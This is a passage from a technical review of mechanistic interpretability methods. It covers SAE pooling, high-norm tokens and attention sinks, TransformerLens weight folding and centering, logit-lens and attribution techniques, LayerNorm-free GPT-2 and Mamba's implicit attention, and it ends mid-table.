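An SAE's activation function is nonlinear, so encoding tokens and then averaging can give a different result from averaging first. For example, suppose a feature computes ReLU(x − 1) and two tokens have x = 3 and x = −1. Encoding each token and then averaging gives (2 + 0)/2 = 1, while averaging first gives x = 1 and a feature value of 0. The SAE probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) encode first and pool afterward, which at least lets each token activate its own features.

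In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. One of these policies, π0.5, uses 50 action tokens. They first trained an SAE on the average of those tokens. When they wrote its reconstruction back into the model, success on simulated tasks fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the SAE explained more than 95% of the variance. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task, and the reconstruction score didn't measure that loss. SAEs trained on separate tokens preserved π0.5's behaviour much better.

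Another policy, SmolVLA, worked about equally well with either kind of SAE. Two others worked with averaging as long as Grant and colleagues wrote the reconstruction back as a residual instead of replacing the activations, which probably preserved some differences between tokens. A substitution test on one policy therefore doesn't establish that averaging is safe on another.

The choice of token also affects which features an SAE can find in a vision transformer. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained separate SAEs on CLIP's class token and patch tokens. In deeper layers, the proportion of features that ever activated rose for the class token and fell for the patches. They interpret this as information moving from the patches to the class token. If so, an SAE trained only on patch tokens from late layers would miss some of the information the model had already gathered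 for its output.

### High-norm tokens in vision transformers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) investigated strange bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer. About 2% of the model's tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, these high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, mostly on background patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

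Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what information they contained. The classifiers identified an ordinary token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, and a high-norm token's position 22.8% of the time. But on a test of recognizing aircraft models, accuracy was 79.1% with one high-norm token, 17.1% with an ordinary token, and 87.3% with the class token. They concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

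They then retrained models with registers, extra learned tokens that the model can use for storage and that researchers discard at the end. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared. With DINOv2, the score of an object-discovery method called LOST rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one set of photographs, but with OpenCLIP it fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) achieves a similar effect without retraining, by editing the activations of the neurons that create the high-norm tokens.

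When an attention map highlights a patch of sky in a model with high-norm tokens, the class token may be attending to information about the whole image that the model stored at that position. The highlight therefore doesn't necessarily show that the classifier relied on the sky. The original DINO's attention maps follow objects closely, but Darcet and colleagues found that DINO was the exception among the models they examined.

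In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on more models. They confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 but found high-norm tokens in some small models as well. In a smaller DINOv2, they found bright spots in the attention map at tokens with ordinary norms, so measuring norms won't find every such spot.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy, in percent, for classifiers trained on different tokens. Swin and PVT have no class token, so their entries in the first column of results use the average of all tokens.

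| Model | Class token or average | One ordinary token | One high-norm token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 74.81 | 55.61 | 57.00 |
| DINOv2-G | 81.56 | 50.04 | 68.33 |
| DeiT3-M | 81.08 | 69.18 | 78.96 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 75.77 | 59.22 | 69.48 |
| Swin-S | 82.01 | 74.12 | 76.16 |
| PVT-b2 | 80.89 | 69.29 | 63.54 |

Baxevanakis and colleagues defined high-norm tokens as each model's longest 2%, so even DINOv2-S, which has no clear outliers, has some. The advantage of high-norm tokens is large in the other three plain vision transformers but small in Swin and reversed in PVT. The loss of position information is also less general than the original study suggested. In DINOv2-G, a token's exact position was predicted correctly for 45.48% of ordinary tokens and 7.60% of high-norm ones, but in OpenCLIP-B the prediction was correct slightly more often for high-norm tokens. In PVT it was correct for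 every high-norm token, which could happen if they always appear in the same place.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Language models also have high-norm tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traced them to a few very large values, called massive activations. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, while the median size was 0.2. Unlike a rogue dimension, which is a whole coordinate, a massive activation is a single value at a particular coordinate and token. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

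The model depends on these values. Setting four of them to zero made LLaMA2-7B's perplexity infinite and cut its average accuracy on other tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their averages over other texts changed almost nothing, and perplexity stayed at 5.47. The values therefore work like constants built into the model, and zeroing them as outliers would break it.

These tokens often act as attention sinks, meaning that other tokens attend to them heavily regardless of what they mean. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how this happens in models such as Llama:

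1. One or two early MLP sublayers write huge values into a few coordinates of certain tokens. The residual stream carries the values forward until late sublayers cancel them.
2. RMSNorm shrinks everything else. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates, one entry of 2,600 makes the root mean square about 41, so an entry of 0.5 becomes roughly 0.01. Tokens with very different content now look almost the same to the next sublayer.
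3. The attention keys computed from these tokens are therefore almost constant, and many heads learn queries that match them. The heads then have a default place to send attention.

To test whether sinks need massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different normalization layers. Sandwich normalization adds another RMSNorm after each sublayer, and DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function applied to each entry separately.

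| Model | Largest activation | Attention sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Sandwich normalization | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The sinks survived without the extreme values, so removing high-norm tokens from an analysis doesn't guarantee that all the sinks are gone. The experiment also shows that a language model can learn to work without massive activations, but a model that has learned to use them still depends on them.

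### What registers store

Sun, Chen and colleagues disagreed with the idea that registers gather information about the image. They replaced every register in DINOv2, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy barely changed at any model size, and for the largest model it stayed at 87.0%. This suggests that registers mainly supply constants to attention, as massive activations do in language models.

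The two findings can both be true. Darcet and colleagues showed that high-norm patches contain information about the image, while the replacement experiment showed that classification doesn't require image-specific information in the registers. The two experiments also used different models, one without registers and one with them. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that adding registers to the classifier's input didn't improve accuracy, so any information in the registers may duplicate what the class token has.

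Registers make attention maps easier to read, partly because the maps leave them out. In the largest DINOv2 with registers, most of the class token's final attention goes to a single register. Suppose a register receives 0.90 of the attention, a dog patch receives 0.01, and the other 195 patches share 0.09 equally. If the register is dropped and the remaining values are rescaled so that the largest is 1, the dog patch becomes 1 and each of the others about 0.05. The map then seems to show strong attention to the dog patch, which received only 1%. Reporting the share of attention that went to omitted tokens would avoid this mistake.

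### Why pipelines drop the first token

SAE training usually minimizes squared error, which gives long vectors more influence. If one token's vector has length 1,000 and 999 others have length 10, the long one contributes about 91% of the total squared length. An SAE could score well by reconstructing that vector perfectly and returning zero for all the others. Dropping the long token makes the score depend on the rest of the text.

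*Gemma Scope* (2024), a widely used collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, leaves out padding and the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. Many pipelines also drop the first token. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that how much this helps depends on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first principal component accounted for 97% of the variance in the middle layer, but only 3% when the first position was removed. In Qwen-2.5-7B, its share remained at 99.7% after the same change, presumably because other positions also contain massive activations.

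When one direction dominates, the usual reconstruction score says little about everything else. If that direction has a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ total unexplained share/(1 − w)

For GPT-2, w is about 0.97 and about 0.4% of the total variance is unexplained, so roughly 13% of the variance outside the dominant direction is unexplained. The gap is larger for Qwen, whose SAE explained 99.96% of all variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

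The dominant direction also distorts which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one increased the model's loss, then checked whether a second SAE, trained from a different random start, had learned a matching feature. In the most affected models, about 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Each SAE represented the same dominant direction with a different set of features. The other components of these features normally cancel, so removing one feature disrupts the cancellation and increases the loss. A researcher could easily mistake such a feature for an important concept.

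Delisle and Tan propose subtracting the dominant direction from the activations before they reach the SAE, then adding it back to the reconstruction. With this change, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features had a match in another run, compared with 4% to 39.5% without it. The change also reduced the damage to the model's performance in the substitution test by up to 44%. It keeps every token, and the model still receives the component it depends on. However, the method doesn't make SAEs stable in general, since only 44% to 68% of all features had a match.

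### What exclusion and rescaling hide

An SAE that never trained on the first token can't be expected to reconstruct it. If a researcher inserts a poor reconstruction there, that alone may make the model fail, much as LLaMA2-7B failed when it lost four activation values. Keeping the first token's original activations avoids the failure, but then the test doesn't measure whether the SAE captures what the model uses at that position. If a head works by sending most of its attention to the first token, an explanation based only on the remaining tokens will miss part of the mechanism.

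The first token can also interfere with pooling. If one coordinate of its activation is always 2,600, it adds 130 to that coordinate's average over a 20-token text but only 65 over a 40-token text. A probe on averaged activations could therefore learn the text's length instead of the intended property. Under max pooling, that coordinate would be 2,600 for every text, whatever the other tokens contained.

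Some kinds of rescaling also limit the influence of long vectors, but the kind in *Gemma Scope* does not. It divides all activations at a given place in the model by one fixed number, so that the same training settings work across layers. This step is reversible and preserves the relative lengths of the tokens' vectors, so it doesn't replace excluding outliers.

Rescaling every token to length one does remove those differences. It turns both (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) into (0.6, 0.8), and the original length is lost unless the researcher saves it separately. Rescaling also prevents features from responding merely to length, which *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues ordinary SAE features often do. A token of length 10 with a cosine of only 0.2 to a feature's direction scores 2, while a token of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9. When an SAE keeps only the highest scores across a batch, it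 can keep the long token's score and drop the short token's, even though the short token is the better match.

Standardizing each coordinate, as in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), has a less obvious risk. If a coordinate is 2,600 on one token in every thousand and about ±0.5 on the rest, its standard deviation is about 82. Standardization then shrinks the ordinary variation to about ±0.006, so failing to reconstruct it adds almost nothing to the SAE's reconstruction error. Leaving out the extreme tokens before computing the standard deviation would prevent this.

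### Adding a beginning-of-sequence token

Some language models always receive a special token at the beginning of a text during training, so dropping position 0 discards none of the text itself. Other models start with the first word, and dropping position 0 removes that word from the analysis.

Adding a beginning token to a model that trained without one could avoid losing the first word, but nobody seems to have tested this directly in published work. Sun, Canziani and colleagues came closest when they placed every vocabulary item at position 0 in seven models. At least 98% of the items developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so at later positions. This suggests that an added token would often develop the massive activations in place of the first word, whose own activations would then change considerably.

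But most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. A beginning token that the model never saw in training could fail to become a sink for the same reason. Before adding one, a researcher can run the same texts with and without it and compare the model's predictions and the vector lengths at the first two positions.

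## Rewriting a model's weights before analysing it

TransformerLens, a widely used library for studying language models, adds a beginning-of-sequence token to the input of most models by default, even those trained without one. According to a comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), an annotated copy of the loading code, attention heads often use the first position as a resting place, so the extra token "empirically seems to give better results". The comment includes no measurements.

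The loading function also rewrites the model's weights. It merges LayerNorm's parameters into neighbouring layers and subtracts averages from several weight matrices, which is meant to make the weights easier to interpret without changing the model's predictions. The predictions do stay the same on GPT-2, but some of these steps would change them on many newer models. Even on GPT-2, a researcher can get different answers from the processed weights than from the raw ones.

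### Folding LayerNorm into the next layer

LayerNorm centers and scales a token's vector, then multiplies each entry by a gain g and adds a bias b. Let n be the vector after centering and scaling. A linear layer with weights W and bias c then computes

(g ⊗ n + b)W + c = n(diag(g)W) + (bW + c)

The library can therefore multiply each row of W by its gain, add bW to c, and reduce LayerNorm to centering and scaling. Suppose the normalized vector n is (1, −1), the gains are (2, 0.5), the LayerNorm biases are (0, 1), and the next layer has a single output with weights (3, 4) and no bias. LayerNorm produces (2, 0.5), and the layer computes 6 + 2 = 8. After folding, the weights are (6, 2) and the bias is 4, so the layer still computes 6 − 2 + 4 = 8.

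The entries of n always add up to zero, so adding the same number to all the weights that multiply n doesn't change the output. The library subtracts the weights' mean, which turns (6, 2) into (2, −2) and leaves the output at 2 + 2 + 4 = 8.

Folding matters most when a researcher interprets the weights directly. Suppose the unembedding's column for the word "ferry" is (3, 4) and an attention head adds (0, 1) to the residual stream. The raw column implies that the head raised the score for "ferry" by 4, while the processed column, (2, −2), implies that the head lowered it by 2, before division by the standard deviation. The processed column is correct because LayerNorm centers (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0.5), the gains scale that to (−1, 0.25), and applying the weights (3, 4) gives −3 + 1 = −2.

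TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that raw weights give "different (wrong) attributions" in analyses based on logits, the scores for each possible next token. The error comes from skipping the gains and the centering, not from the raw weights themselves. A researcher working with the raw weights will also get −2 if they pass the head's output through the original LayerNorm, leaving out the bias and holding the scale fixed.

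### Centering the weights

The second default step centers every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, along with the embeddings and biases. If a neuron's output vector is (4, 2, 0), the library replaces it with (2, 0, −2). The residual stream then differs from the original only by a constant added to every entry of a token's vector. In GPT-2, this constant has no effect on the output, because a LayerNorm subtracts it before every sublayer and before the unembedding.

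Rewriting the weights doesn't change the model's predictions, but it can change measurements on the residual stream. The vector (4, 2, 0, 6) has a length of 7.48, while its centered version, (1, −1, −3, 3), has a length of 4.47. The centered length is more useful for a LayerNorm model because it is proportional to the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by. But two researchers who plot vector lengths for the same model can get different curves if only one of them rewrote the weights.

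The third step centers the unembedding across the vocabulary, which subtracts the same number s from every logit. Softmax ignores such a shift:

e^(zᵢ − s) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ − s) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Centering the unembedding subtracts the mean logit from every logit, so logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2, with the same probabilities. This makes individual logits easier to interpret, since a component that raises every logit by 10 no longer appears to favour any particular token. However, the processed logits won't match the original model's. TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode attributes this mismatch to folding, although it also calls folding mathematically equivalent. The mismatch comes from centering, so a parity test on processed weights should compare log-probabilities instead of logits.

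A fourth step moves the attention heads' value biases into the sublayer's output bias. Each head's attention weights add up to one, so a constant in every value vector comes out as the same constant, wherever the head attends. This doesn't depend on the model's normalization layers, so the step also works for RMSNorm models. However, researchers then see part of what seemed to be a head's output attributed to the whole layer.

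### Where the derivation fails

Centering the writing weights relies on LayerNorm subtracting the mean, which RMSNorm doesn't do. The vector (3, 1) has a root mean square of 2.24, so RMSNorm turns it into (1.34, 0.45). Centering it first gives (1, −1), which RMSNorm leaves unchanged because its root mean square is 1. The next layer would therefore receive a different input. Folding RMSNorm's gains is still exact because, as in LayerNorm, they multiply the entries after the division.

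Centering the unembedding fails in models that cap their logits. Gemma 2, for example, replaces each logit z with 30·tanh(z/30), which keeps all logits between −30 and 30. Suppose two tokens have logits of 40 and 20. The cap turns them into 26.1 and 17.5, which are 8.6 apart. Centering them first gives 10 and −10, which the cap turns into 9.6 and −9.6, a gap of 19.3. The odds in favour of the first token rise from about 5,500 to 1 to about 240 million to 1. The top token stays the same, so a test that checks only the model's top choice would miss the error.

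Some models put the normalization somewhere else. OLMo 2 normalizes each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the sublayers take the unnormalized stream as input. Centering the stream can therefore change what they compute. For example, a neuron with weights (1, 1) computes 4 from the vector (3, 1) but 0 from the centered vector (1, −1). The normalization also has no linear layer directly after it to absorb its gains, because the next operation is an addition.

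### What the code refuses, skips or lets through

The loading code handles most of these cases. The table describes the older loading function, which the library's current version still includes. The RMSNorm row comes from an earlier version of the code, TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%*.

| Model or setting | Behaviour of the loading function |
|---|---|
| BERT or T5 | Stops with an error that names the right class to use |
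| RMSNorm | Folds the gains, skips centering the writing weights and prints a warning |
| OLMo 2 | Turns off folding and centering of the writing weights, with a warning |
| Capped logits | Turns off centering of the unembedding, with a warning |
| Shortformer position embeddings | Turns off all three steps, with a warning |
| Mixture-of-experts | Skips folding, with a warning |
| 16-bit weights | Prints a warning and processes the weights anyway |

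Folding is mathematically exact, but multiplying and storing low-precision numbers adds small rounding errors, which is the reason for the warning about 16-bit weights. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* recommends skipping weight processing for mixture-of-experts models partly because a small error can send a token to a different expert.

The checks for capped logits and OLMo 2 run only when the library loads a model by name. Researchers can also process a model after loading or training it, using a separate method called process_weights_. This method centers the unembedding by default, and neither it nor the function it calls contains either check. Someone who loads Gemma 2 without processing and then calls this method may therefore change the model's predictions without seeing a warning. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, users should disable bias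 folding and weight centering for RMSNorm, but both are on by default in the function that folds the weights.

A less obvious gap seems to affect a few small research models that use LayerNorm inside the network but RMSNorm just before the unembedding, because of an old training bug according to a code comment. The earlier version of the code correctly skips centering the writing weights for these models. But it appears to subtract the mean from each token's unembedding column during folding, which is safe only after a LayerNorm. A column of (1, 1) would become (0, 0), and the logit for an RMSNorm output of (1.34, 0.45) would fall from 1.79 to 0. This conclusion comes from reading the code, so someone should run one of these models to confirm it.

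### Version 3.0

In April 2026, TransformerLens stopped processing weights by default in its recommended loading method. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, explains that earlier versions reimplemented every architecture, so any difference from the original code could become a bug. The new recommended loader, TransformerBridge, keeps the original implementation from Hugging Face, the main public source of such models, and adds points where researchers can read or change activations. It supported 48 architectures at launch.

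Researchers who want the old processing must now call enable_compatibility_mode() after loading the model. They can also use the method to skip individual steps, or to keep the old activation names without changing the weights. The processing overwrites the weights in place, so anyone who needs the original weights again must reload the model.

The new default is safer for unfamiliar architectures, since it applies no processing step that could be wrong for them, but it creates a different risk for existing analyses. If a researcher changes only the loading line in a script that multiplies a head's output by the unembedding, the script will still run without an error. However, the unembedding will no longer include the gains, and the scores may even change sign, as in the "ferry" example. The TransformerLens migration guide mentions that such analyses depend on the processing.

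The new loader also fixes a problem that arises because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding. Centering the unembedding in place would subtract the average token vector from every embedding, and LayerNorm wouldn't undo that, because the vector's entries aren't all equal. TransformerLens copies the matrix first and centers only the copy. The new loader also checks for capped logits inside its processing function, so the gap in process_weights_ doesn't affect anyone using the bridge.

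Compatibility mode has two documented exceptions, both about where the library reads activations. In most models, the points named as inputs to attention and the MLP give the residual stream before normalization. In OLMo 2 and BERT-style models, they give the residual stream after the attention sublayer, because the normalization is elsewhere in the block. A plot comparing "the input to attention" in Llama and OLMo 2 would therefore compare different stages of the computation.

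DeepSeek V2, V3 and R1 are the other exception. Their attention compresses the information for keys and values into one smaller vector and derives both from it. The library normally lets a researcher change the input to the queries, keys or values separately, but it doesn't offer those points for DeepSeek because the compressed vector has no clean division between keys and values. Leaving them out is better than inventing them, since code that split the vector in half and labeled the halves "key" and "value" would run without an error even though the labels would be wrong.

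### The logit lens

Many researchers process weights in order to use the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the residual stream after some middle layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

lens(x) = LN_final(x)·W_U

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, so a researcher can follow the model's apparent top prediction from layer to layer. On GPT-2, these predictions often become sensible well before the last layer.

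The lens relies on the assumption that middle layers encode predictions in the same directions as the final layer, and that the remaining layers would add nothing. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues reported that the lens often fails on other models, including BLOOM, GPT-Neo and a small OPT model. On BLOOM and OPT, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. Even where the lens worked better, it systematically gave some tokens higher probability than the final layer did.

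They proposed the tuned lens, which adds a learned linear map and a learned offset for each layer:

tuned lens(x) = LN_final(Ax + b)·W_U

Training adjusts only A and b, not the model's own weights, so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. If later layers usually add some constant vector, b can supply it, and if the directions change between layers, A can translate them. The tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

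A trained lens learns from the model's final outputs, so it may find information that is present in a middle layer but that the model doesn't use in that form. Belrose and colleagues partly addressed this with causal experiments, which found that the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens's output also tended to influence the model's. The logit lens has nothing to train, so it can't learn to extract unused information, but it can miss a prediction that is there. Nonsense output from the logit lens at a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer has no prediction.

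Both lenses are still in use, and newer ones don't always improve on them. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, a forum post, found that the newer J-Lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. The answer's rank under J-Lens was 11,184 in the first layer tested and reached single digits only in the last, where the logit lens was almost perfect. Refitting J-Lens on 150 sequences hardly changed the results. However, the logit lens has worked best on GPT-2, so J-Lens might do better on other models.

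The same post describes a bias, added to each token's score in the final step, that affects both methods. It reports a correlation of 0.656 between this bias and the logarithm of the token's frequency. GPT-2 has no separate output bias, so this one presumably comes from folding the final LayerNorm's bias into the unembedding. The lens adds the same bias at every layer, whatever the input. When an early layer seems to predict "the" or a comma, some of that prediction may come from the bias, and a researcher can check by subtracting it.

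### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures how much each component contributed to a token's logit. The final residual-stream vector is the sum of the outputs of the embedding, attention heads and MLPs, so the method multiplies each output by the unembedding separately. LayerNorm complicates this because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the outputs together. The usual solution is to store the standard deviation from the original forward pass and divide every output by it, much as some relevance methods freeze LayerNorm's scale.

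Suppose the residual stream has four entries, and a token's logit is the first entry after LayerNorm. One group of components adds (1, −1, 0, 0), and a later head adds (0, 0, 3, −3). The total is (1, −1, 3, −3), with a standard deviation of 2.24, so the logit is 0.45. With the standard deviation frozen at 2.24, the first group gets a score of 0.45 and the later head gets 0, and these scores add up to the logit.

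Without the later head, however, the standard deviation would be only 0.71, and the logit would be 1.41. The head therefore lowered the logit by 0.97, yet it received a score of 0. The logit lens would show the drop from 1.41 before the head to 0.45 after it, because it recalculates the scale at each layer. But it wouldn't show whether the head had written against the token or only enlarged the vector.

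### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, they compared direct logit attribution with the head's direct effect, found by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and recalculating LayerNorm. For the logit of the correct next token, over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average difference between the two measures was 49% of the average direct effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%.

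They then removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. Their replacement still subtracts the mean, but it divides by a fixed number instead of each token's standard deviation, which makes it linear. Removing every LayerNorm at once broke the models beyond repair, but removing them one at a time, with some further training after each, worked. They also added a penalty that encouraged vectors at different positions to have similar standard deviations.

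The table shows each model's loss (lower is better) on a filtered version of the Pile, a large collection of text. The middle column is for a control model that received the same amount of further training but kept its LayerNorms.

| Model | Original | Trained further | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
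| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Performance drops only slightly, and in GPT-2 Large most of the drop comes from the extra training. On the unfiltered Pile, though, the average loss of GPT-2 XL rose from 2.44 to 130. A tiny number of sequences caused this, since the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. On those sequences, the model assigned extremely high probability to wrong tokens.

In the models without LayerNorm, direct logit attribution matches the direct effect exactly. The error in GPT-2 Small fell from 49% to 0%, while the control's was 58%. The error must be zero without LayerNorm, because applying a linear function to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. The 49% is more informative, and finding it didn't require removing LayerNorm, since both measures can run on the original model. The altered models are useful because a researcher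 can split their logits among components without choosing between two conflicting measures.

The 49% error is an average over all heads, so it doesn't mean that half of the published findings from direct logit attribution are wrong. Heads with large effects could still come out in the right order. Researchers also often explain the difference between two candidate tokens instead of a single logit, and Baroni and colleagues didn't measure the error for that. Frozen scores aren't simply an approximation of direct effects either, since they add up to the logit and direct effects generally don't. In the four-entry example, the direct effects are 0.45 and −0.97, which add up to −0.52, but the logit is 0.45. Still, researchers who claim that a head has no effect on a prediction because its frozen score is near zero should check by removing the head.

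Direct logit attribution is most likely to miss confidence neurons, which are neurons in the last MLP that have large output weights but affect all logits about equally. Centering the unembedding removes an equal effect on all logits, so these neurons should score close to zero. However, a large output from them increases the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by, which shrinks the differences between the model's logits and makes its predictions less confident. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, the loss rose in the original model but didn't change in the version without LayerNorm.

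The altered GPT-2 Medium was also more overconfident. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first error as 0.0019, but gives its interval as 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. That is fair for average loss in GPT-2, but the overconfidence suggests that LayerNorm helps the model express uncertainty.

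Removing LayerNorm also changed the first token's vector, which grows to a length of about 3,600 in the original GPT-2 Medium but stays between about 300 and 500 without LayerNorm. The share of heads that send at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell less, from 55% to 45%. The penalty on uneven spreads encouraged this change, although Baroni and colleagues also saw it in runs without the penalty. The altered models are therefore not exact stand-ins for GPT-2, and a circuit found in one of them is a hypothesis that still needs to be tested in the original.

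### Attribution patching did not improve

Interpretability researchers often blamed LayerNorm for the errors in attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching. Nanda, who popularized the method, called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" because its gradient is zero for changes along the existing vector.

Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to choose the correct one of two names. They estimated the effect of replacing the residual stream before each layer and compared the estimates with the effects of actual replacements. Removing LayerNorm did not reduce the error, although it was expected to. The average improvement over the control was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so the estimates may have become slightly worse. The accompanying post, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference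 Time*, names softmax and the MLPs as the likely remaining causes of error.

This seems to conflict with the results of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, whose relevance patching greatly improved the estimates for GPT-2 Small's residual stream on a similar task. If LayerNorm alone had caused the poor estimates, removing it should have helped too, so much of the gain may come from relevance patching's rule for GELU. The comparison is imperfect because a network trained to work without LayerNorm differs from the original and the two groups measured accuracy differently. Running relevance patching on GPT-2 Small with one rule at a time would show how much each rule contributes.

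### Ignoring the mean direction in CLIP

Centering is also useful outside language models, if the architecture permits it. *From Weights to Concepts*, a 2026 analysis of CLIP's vision transformers, describes attention heads from their weights alone. For each head, it combines the matrices that read values from the residual stream and write the result back. It then splits the combined matrix into pairs of directions, one that the head reads and one that it writes, and looks for words that match them.

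Before doing this, it folds LayerNorm's gains and biases into the weights that read from the stream and removes the all-ones direction from both the reading and the writing weights. Moving a vector along that direction adds the same number to every entry. As in GPT-2, a LayerNorm comes before every sublayer and before the final projection, which here maps into the space that images share with text, so that direction can't affect the model's output. Leaving it in could make a head seem to write strongly in a direction that has no effect on later layers.

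The analysis also leaves out LayerNorm's division. This is harmless here because dividing a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction. The omission would matter for a claim about how strongly a head affects the output, for the same reason that frozen scores can miss a head's effect in GPT-2.

To name a direction, the analysis passes it through the final LayerNorm and CLIP's output projection, much as the logit lens does with a residual-stream vector. It also needs to map a combination of words back to a direction in the residual stream. Doing this exactly would require undoing the final LayerNorm's gains and biases, but the method skips that step because attempts to include it gave worse results. Unlike removing the mean direction, which the architecture justifies, this choice has only those results to support it, so anyone who ports the method to another model would have to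 test it again.

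## Applying transformer tools to recurrent, state-space and mixture-of-experts models

Most of the ports described so far moved tools from earlier architectures to the transformer. Researchers now also apply transformer tools to newer designs. Recurrent models replace attention with a fixed-size memory, and mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP with many smaller ones.

The best-studied of the new recurrent models is Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023. It belongs to a family called state-space models. For each channel, a layer keeps a state h and updates it at every token:

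h_t = A_t·h_{t−1} + B_t·x_t

y_t = C_t·h_t

A_t sets how much of the old state carries over, B_t sets how much of the new input enters, and C_t reads the state out. Mamba computes all three from the current token, so it can keep a name in the state and let a comma fade. The state has several entries per channel, but the examples here use one. If A_t is 0.5 and B_t and C_t are 1 at every step, the inputs 8, 4 and 2 give states of 8, 8 and 6.

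Before the state-space step, a Mamba layer uses a short convolution to mix each token with the three before it, then applies SiLU. Mamba has no separate MLPs, but after the state-space step the layer multiplies the output by a gate, much as a gated MLP does, and adds a projection of the result to the residual stream.

### Rewriting the state as an attention table

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that the state-space step can be written as a table of weights between tokens, like an attention table. Starting from an empty state and substituting each line into the next gives

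h₁ = B₁x₁

h₂ = A₂B₁x₁ + B₂x₂

h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃

Multiplying h₃ by C₃ makes the third output a weighted sum of the three inputs. In general, the weight of token j in output i is

M_ij = C_i·(A_i·A_{i−1}·…·A_{j+1})·B_j

for every j up to i, and zero for later tokens. In the example, the third row of the table is (0.25, 0.5, 1), and 0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 2 gives the correct output of 6.

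The table is exact for this step, but it differs from ordinary attention in two ways. Without a softmax, the weights can be negative and a row needn't add up to one. If C₃ were −1, the row would be (−0.25, −0.5, −1). There are also far more tables, because every channel has its own. A small vision version of Mamba has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three heads. To run attention rollout, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf average the tables over all channels, so weights of 0.8 in one channel and −0.8 in another would cancel, and the token would seem to have no influence.

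### What the table leaves out

This first table omits the convolution, the SiLU and the gate. Because of the convolution, a column that seems to belong to one token describes a blend of that token and the three before it. The gate can shrink a whole row or flip its sign. If the gate's input is −1.28, SiLU turns it into −0.28, and the row (0.25, 0.5, 1) becomes (−0.07, −0.14, −0.28).

The same three researchers added the missing parts in a second paper, *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024). Their fuller table is a product of four matrices, one each for the gate, the state-space step, the SiLU and the convolution. They compared the two versions by hiding parts of ImageNet photographs and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. A lower area is better when the most relevant pixels are hidden first, and a higher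 area is better when the least relevant are.

| Heatmap method | Order of hiding | Mamba, first table | Mamba, fuller table | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | most relevant first | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
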